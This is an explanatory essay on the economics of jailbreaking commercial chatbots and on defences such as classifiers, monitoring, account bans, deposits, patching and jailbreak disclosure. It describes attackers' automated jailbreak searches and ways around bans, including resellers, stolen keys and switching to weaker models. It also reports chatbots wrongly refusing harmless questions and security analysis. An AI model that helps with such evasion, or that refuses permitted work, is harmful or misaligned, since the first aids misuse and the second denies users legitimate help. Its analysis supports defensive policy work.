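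Misusers' choices are mixed evidence on whether hosted models help them more than free ones. One hacker in Cisco Talos's logs switched to an uncensored model after a refusal, but Boko Haram's units paid for commercial services. Other misusers stole access keys or bought accounts from resellers to use Claude. They would hardly have gone to this trouble if they thought a free model was just as good, although some may have wanted a convenient tool they already knew. Developers' reports also exaggerate the popularity of hosted models, because they leave out private use of open-weight ones.

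A jailbreak of a leading model is most useful to someone who needs its abilities before open-weight models catch up. In hacking, a lead of a few months can matter a great deal, because the first attacker to find a flaw can use it before anyone repairs it. Someone planning a biological attack may be able to wait, since laboratory methods still work after others learn them. In that case, a jailbreak may only bring the attack forward by some months, unless developers of open-weight models manage to keep the dangerous knowledge out of their models.

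## How defenders can raise the cost again

The developers that have worked hardest on their safeguards have made jailbreaks much harder to find, so premise 5, that defenders cannot make jailbreaking difficult again, looks false for a single chatbot. It is more plausible for the whole market, because an attacker who is blocked by one chatbot's safeguards can switch to another chatbot. Most measures also make chatbots less useful, less private or harder to get for people who mean no harm.

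### Layered classifiers

Classifiers mainly raise the number of candidate jailbreaks an attacker has to try. If a new classifier blocked nine out of ten jailbreaks that used to work on Grok 4.5 for hacking, an attacker would need to try about ten times as many candidates to find one that works. The average cost FAR.AI reported would then rise from $24 to about $240.

Several layers work far better than one only if they have different weaknesses. Three layers that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 0.1% if their misses were independent, but 10% if the same attacks got past all three. Gleave told the Cognitive Revolution podcast that probes save computing power but make a developer's defences more alike, because the defences then depend on the same activity inside the model. If he could have only one layer, he would monitor the model's written reasoning, because even a jailbroken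 model tends to discuss the harmful plan there.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++, from January 2026, shows that this kind of defence now needs much less computation. A light classifier screens all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a heavier one. With the probes, this cut computation fortyfold compared with running the heavier classifier on everything. The system refused about 0.05% of real traffic. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a policy paper from a Washington think tank, notes that testers spent over 1,700 hours on 198,000 attempts without finding a universal jailbreak.

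But a month later, UK AISI reported its automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers, which cost a few hundred dollars to run on accounts exempt from bans. In April, according to CNAS, the institute also found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. It then developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days.

Gleave still thinks defenders now have the advantage in stopping detailed, extended help with harmful projects, because the model has to understand the harmful goal and pursue it for thousands of tokens without any monitor noticing. He previously believed the opposite for most of a decade. UK AISI's results suggest the advantage is smaller against experts, but they don't refute him, since few attackers have the institute's skills or its freedom from bans.

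Some evidence also suggests that a developer can quickly make its models harder to jailbreak in the domains it chooses. Timm and colleagues found that ten of the expert's candidates were universal jailbreaks in biology for the older Grok 4.3, but none were for Grok 4.5. The newer model did no better overall in the other four domains.

Even a refusal rate of 0.05% affects many people. If a chatbot receives 10 million requests a day (an invented figure) and ten of them are seriously harmful, at that rate it refuses about 5,000, nearly all of them harmless. A wider safety margin raises that number. Gleave says Fable 5 treated his question about how sake ferments as a biology question and passed it to a weaker model.

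Most people can do without a chatbot's answers about fermentation, but programmers can't avoid cybersecurity so easily, because malicious code can closely resemble ordinary system software. Refusals can also hurt defenders. Gleave says that closed models refused to help OpenAI analyze how one of its test agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, so OpenAI had to use an open-weight model.

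### Monitoring across many requests

An attacker who splits a project into harmless-looking pieces can get past a classifier that reads one message at a time. Monitoring across conversations makes this riskier for the attacker, because the developer may recognise the project and ban them before they finish. It also makes widely used jailbreaks stop working sooner.

Gleave expects this kind of monitoring to matter more as people give chatbots longer tasks, since a harmful purpose is hard to disguise throughout a long project. Developers may not yet be making full use of clues to a user's purpose. In FAR.AI's tests, the models refused openly malicious requests almost every time when asked plainly. Once the tester added a jailbreak, those requests got through nearly as easily as technical ones with no stated purpose.

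Monitoring reduces users' privacy. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study and stop jailbreaks, and admits that this has hurt it with customers. A law firm or hospital might not be able to accept such a rule.

Monitoring can also catch people too late, as it did with the rocket group in Yemen.

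### When bans cost more than queries

Account bans can make a cheap automated search expensive. Suppose a search needs 500,000 queries and the developer flags half of them. If the developer bans each account after 100 flags, an account lasts for 200 queries and the search uses up 2,500 accounts.

The queries cost $10,000 at 2 cents each, and the replacement accounts cost another $50,000 at $20 each. The table shows how the total changes with the developer's rules and the attacker's methods. All the inputs are invented.

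| Situation | Accounts used | Query bill | Account bill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban after 100 flags, $20 an account | 2,500 | $10,000 | $50,000 | $60,000 |
| Ban after 1,000 flags | 250 | $10,000 | $5,000 | $15,000 |
| Reseller supplies accounts at $2 each | 2,500 | $10,000 | $5,000 | $15,000 |
| Attacker sends three times as many queries, but only 5% get flagged | 750 | $30,000 | $15,000 | $45,000 |

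Opening 2,500 accounts by hand would also take about 417 hours, at ten minutes each. Criminals have begun to automate this, so the price of an account probably matters more than the work of opening one.

Bans do much less against a short search. In the earlier example of FAR.AI's cost formula, the attacker needed 875 queries before any correction for near-duplicates. If the developer flagged half of those queries, the attacker would lose four accounts and finish on a fifth. Bans are therefore most useful on a model that is already hard to jailbreak, because the search lasts long enough for the lost accounts to add up.

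A limit of 100 flags would rarely catch an ordinary user. If the developer wrongly flags one request in 2,000, that user would have to send about 200,000 requests to reach the limit. But a security professional whose requests look suspicious one time in ten would reach it after 1,000 requests, which an AI coding agent can send in days.

### Deposits and identity checks

Resellers weaken bans by selling accounts cheaply. Anthropic has tried to block accounts from China, yet Gleave says everyone he knows there has an account. He would require a minimum deposit instead of an identity check.

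A developer could require each new account to prepay $50, and keep the balance if it bans the account. In the example, an account uses only $4 before the ban, so the attacker would forfeit $46 each time, or $115,000 in all. An honest customer would lose nothing, because the deposit pays for later use. The deposit would still exclude people who can't spare $50, and it wouldn't stop someone using a stolen key, since the money belongs to the victim. Gleave also mentions that developers don't always know who is using a model through services such as OpenRouter, which pass on requests from many customers.

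Identity checks make replacement accounts even more expensive and attackers easier to trace. If a stolen identity that passes the check costs $200, replacing 2,500 accounts costs $500,000. But the best evidence on existing restrictions is discouraging, because many people have got around Anthropic's limits on where it offers Claude.

Requiring identity checks for sensitive uses makes more sense than requiring them for everyone. Anthropic expects to block hacking tests and exploit development on Fable 5 until it can better limit them to people it trusts. A good identity check could therefore reduce wrongful refusals for professionals who pass it. Students, freelancers and people from some countries might not pass. Knowing who someone is also reveals little about what they intend to do, as the computing students in the Chinese espionage case showed.

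### Fast patching

Patching limits how often attackers can reuse a jailbreak, and it works best when one fix blocks many related jailbreaks. Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, and by the end of the month Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic has since set up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock, and it promises to begin temporary fixes for the worst jailbreaks as soon as it confirms how severe they are.

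The new classifier also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. Anthropic sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so users usually get a weaker model's answer instead of nothing. But if every patch made the classifiers slightly more likely to flag requests, more and more harmless ones would be blocked unless the developer went back and corrected the mistakes.

Developers disagree about how easy it is to patch jailbreaks. Google argues that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines, so a disclosure programme is the wrong approach. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026) that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

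### Why researchers struggle to report jailbreaks

A developer can patch a jailbreak only after learning about it, and many people who find jailbreaks have no safe way to report them. In October 2025, for example, Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI) about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given detailed help with a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

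Barton-Cooper and Gleave found concrete reporting routes at only two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. Both pay for jailbreaks that produce help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but a researcher must first be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed. It is also unclear whether a researcher may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness.

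Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google's alternative is the feedback button in its chatbot, which lets a user complain about an answer but not describe the method that produced it.

Researchers who look for jailbreaks outside the official programmes risk having their accounts banned, because seeking harmful answers breaks developers' rules. The legal protections for security research may not cover jailbreaking either. Account bans deter attackers, but they can also deter people who would have reported what they found. Some researchers instead publish their jailbreaks on social media, where anyone can use them until the developer responds.

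Companies also have reasons not to want jailbreak reports. A written warning could help someone who later sues the company for negligence, and confirming a universal jailbreak is embarrassing. Each developer also judges severity for itself. Gleave says one developer treated a finding as an emergency, while another said the same kind of finding wasn't on its roadmap.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to accept reports all year, publish how they rate them, and let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay. They also want researchers to be free to tell governments and other affected companies. Later, an independent clearinghouse would check reports, warn every affected developer at once, and publish figures on how long fixes take.

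They follow the example of the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled reports of software flaws in this way since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to the centre. The tool depends on developers agreeing to take part.

A clearinghouse would hold a collection of working jailbreaks, which would make it a target for theft, and rewards might lead more people to look for jailbreaks. These risks seem smaller than those of the present arrangement, in which researchers may publish a jailbreak before anyone has fixed it. Gleave's organisation tests models for developers, so he has a professional interest in outside testing, but Anthropic has already shown that a more open approach is possible. Its programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 doesn't pay researchers, but it requires no non-disclosure agreement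 and lets them tell other companies what they find.

### The weakest-model problem

Better safeguards on one chatbot protect the public less than the developer's own tests suggest, because an attacker can try another. In FAR.AI's July results, the cheapest universal jailbreak cost about $58, for Grok 4.5. That price would have been the same if Anthropic had made Fable 5 ten times harder to break. If SpaceXAI had made Grok 4.5 as hard to break as the two strongest models, the lowest price would have risen to $278, for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It would have passed $14,200 only if Google had done the same with Gemini.

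Safeguards on the most capable model still protect against misuse that requires abilities other models lack, because someone it refuses may have to accept worse help elsewhere. They add little protection against tasks that a poorly defended rival does just as well.

Moving between chatbots also carries some risk for the attacker. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes a race over which happens first: he gives up, attracts attention or finds a model that helps him. But if he sends 30 suspicious requests to each of four developers, each developer sees only its own 30. The Frontier Model Forum has arranged for its members to share information about jailbreaks, which could help, but outsiders can't tell how much members use the arrangement.

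Recent tests suggest that the gap between developers has not closed. On November 18, 2026, Gray Swan reported that each attempt to break the chemical safeguards of Google's Gemini 4 Neon had a 5.7% chance of succeeding, about four times the 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. For biological safeguards, the figures were 6.2% and 2.9%.

Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, tested models with 1,849 requests for help with cyber misuse. The two best closed models gave a forbidden answer less than 1% of the time, and every closed model did so less than 16% of the time. The leading open-weight model did so 44% of the time. None of the measures discussed so far apply to a model that the attacker runs himself.

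### FAR.AI's Minimal Standard

To address the weakest-model problem, FAR.AI proposes a Minimal Standard that it thinks every leading developer should meet. Under the standard, a model should have reasonable, up-to-date safeguards that stop known or easily found jailbreaks from reliably producing usable help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass harm. Version 1.0 covers the 67 techniques in FAR.AI's test and combinations of them.

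Timm and colleagues argue that this is a fair demand because companies already use the necessary defences in their products. Besides classifiers and monitoring the model's reasoning, they recommend training models to put the developer's instructions above the user's, and testing combinations of attacks instead of one technique at a time. Governments could require the standard for AI they buy, or use it to decide which models to test more closely.

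The standard sets a low bar because it leaves out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which a skilled attacker would use on a well-defended model. FAR.AI accepts this and says that passing doesn't make a model secure. The standard is more useful for identifying developers that have neglected known defences, since their models are the easiest to jailbreak.

Developers might also train their models to resist the 67 techniques without making them much safer against other attacks. FAR.AI plans to update the list, which should limit this problem but would make scores from different years harder to compare.

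The published definition sets no limit on wrongful refusals, so a chatbot that refused every chemistry question could do well under it. This is a serious omission, because the easiest way to pass may be to make the model less useful. Setting a maximum refusal rate for harmless expert questions would help.

FAR.AI may also be too optimistic that every weakness it found is fixable. Gemini and Grok resisted its biology attacks but not its chemical ones, which suggests that their developers know how to build good safeguards and haven't applied them everywhere. Gleave agrees in part, but says biology has a clearer boundary between safe and dangerous questions. Much of the sensitive knowledge about chemical weapons is about manufacturing, which has many legitimate uses. Making the chemical safeguards as strong as the biological ones would probably mean refusing more honest chemists.

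### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government responded to a jailbreak with a much blunter measure. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, along with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted partners. On June 12 the government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone.

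The US government ordered Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, apparently the first time Washington had forced a commercial AI product offline, according to The Next Web's *US government orders Anthropic to kill Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The order was an export control, which restricts who may receive a technology. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* reports that the jailbreak Amazon's researchers had found triggered the order. CNAS says the government acted after Anthropic didn't immediately fix the problem and disable access.

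The two sides disagreed about what the jailbreak could do. Anthropic says the jailbreak led Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When the company tested other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model could write the same exploit code, including Haiku 4.5, one of its weakest. If Anthropic is right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new, and withdrawing Fable 5 did little to stop them.

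Officials took a much more serious view. According to a WIRED report summarised in AInauten's *The White House Wants Anthropic to Block All Jailbreaks*, the National Security Agency had concluded that people could disable Fable 5's safeguards and reach Mythos's restricted abilities in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. That would be a far stronger reason to act, because people couldn't get those abilities from a weaker chatbot. WIRED also reported that officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build.

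Without the agency's evidence, it is hard to tell who was right about the danger. Anthropic described its tests in detail, but it had a strong commercial interest in the answer. The order fit neither side's view well, because it targeted foreigners and a jailbreak works equally well for Americans.

It also took the model away from people who defend computer systems. The law firm Steptoe cites an open letter in which security leaders, led by Alex Stamos, complained that the government had done this "without any real risk to justify it".

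The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1, after 19 days, with the new classifier. Bove (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change and said officials had worked with Anthropic for two weeks. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, to report significant jailbreaks quickly, and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research. DW reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at launch.

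### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

One problem was the lack of an agreed way to judge how severe a jailbreak was. Politico's *White House Works With Anthropic on AI Model Security Rules* (2026) reported that White House officials and Anthropic were drafting a framework to rate security flaws in new models and guide government intervention. Anthropic then published an early draft for cyber jailbreaks, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

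The draft, which Anthropic calls the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The rating starts from capability gain, the measure of how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, and adds three other scores:

- **Breadth** is how many different attacks the jailbreak helps with.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
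- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

Reviewers can raise the final rating if the scores miss something important, such as a jailbreak that will take a long time to fix, but they can't lower it.

How easy a jailbreak is to find affects its rating through a discoverability score. One that takes specialists months to find scores zero, while one that is public or nearly as easy to find gets the full score. The same jailbreak should therefore score higher as automated search improves.

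If Anthropic's account of the Amazon jailbreak is correct, the jailbreak added almost no capability and would probably rate CJS-0. Ignoring a jailbreak that adds nothing is reasonable, but capability gain is measured partly against other companies' models, so a rival's badly defended model can make a jailbreak of a well-defended one look unimportant. If several developers reasoned this way, each could point to the others' models as a reason not to act.

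CNAS proposes that government agencies rate jailbreaks. Its system also considers whether a jailbreak works for only a single exchange or throughout a long task, which matters a lot for hacking. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own system, which Ferreira compares to CVSS, the standard scoring system for software flaws. A shared scale would make it easier to respond to each jailbreak in proportion to its severity, but someone other than the developer would still have to check the scores.

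### What governments can require

The US government has so far relied mostly on cooperation. An executive order of June 2, 2026, created a clearinghouse through which agencies share information on cybersecurity flaws, and Anthropic has agreed to take part. In August, the White House also finished a voluntary framework for testing leading models, but it had not published the framework when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, says only the participating companies can see the details, so outsiders can't tell how much resistance to jailbreaks the framework calls for. Because the framework is voluntary, a company that neglects its safeguards can decline to join.

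The European Union has clearer legal powers. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's powers suit the weakest-model problem better than an order against one chatbot. A developer with poor safeguards saves money while the public bears most of the risk, and a large enough fine would outweigh those savings. The Commission could press whichever company has the weakest safeguards, as long as that company sells in Europe. But the Commission could not recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.
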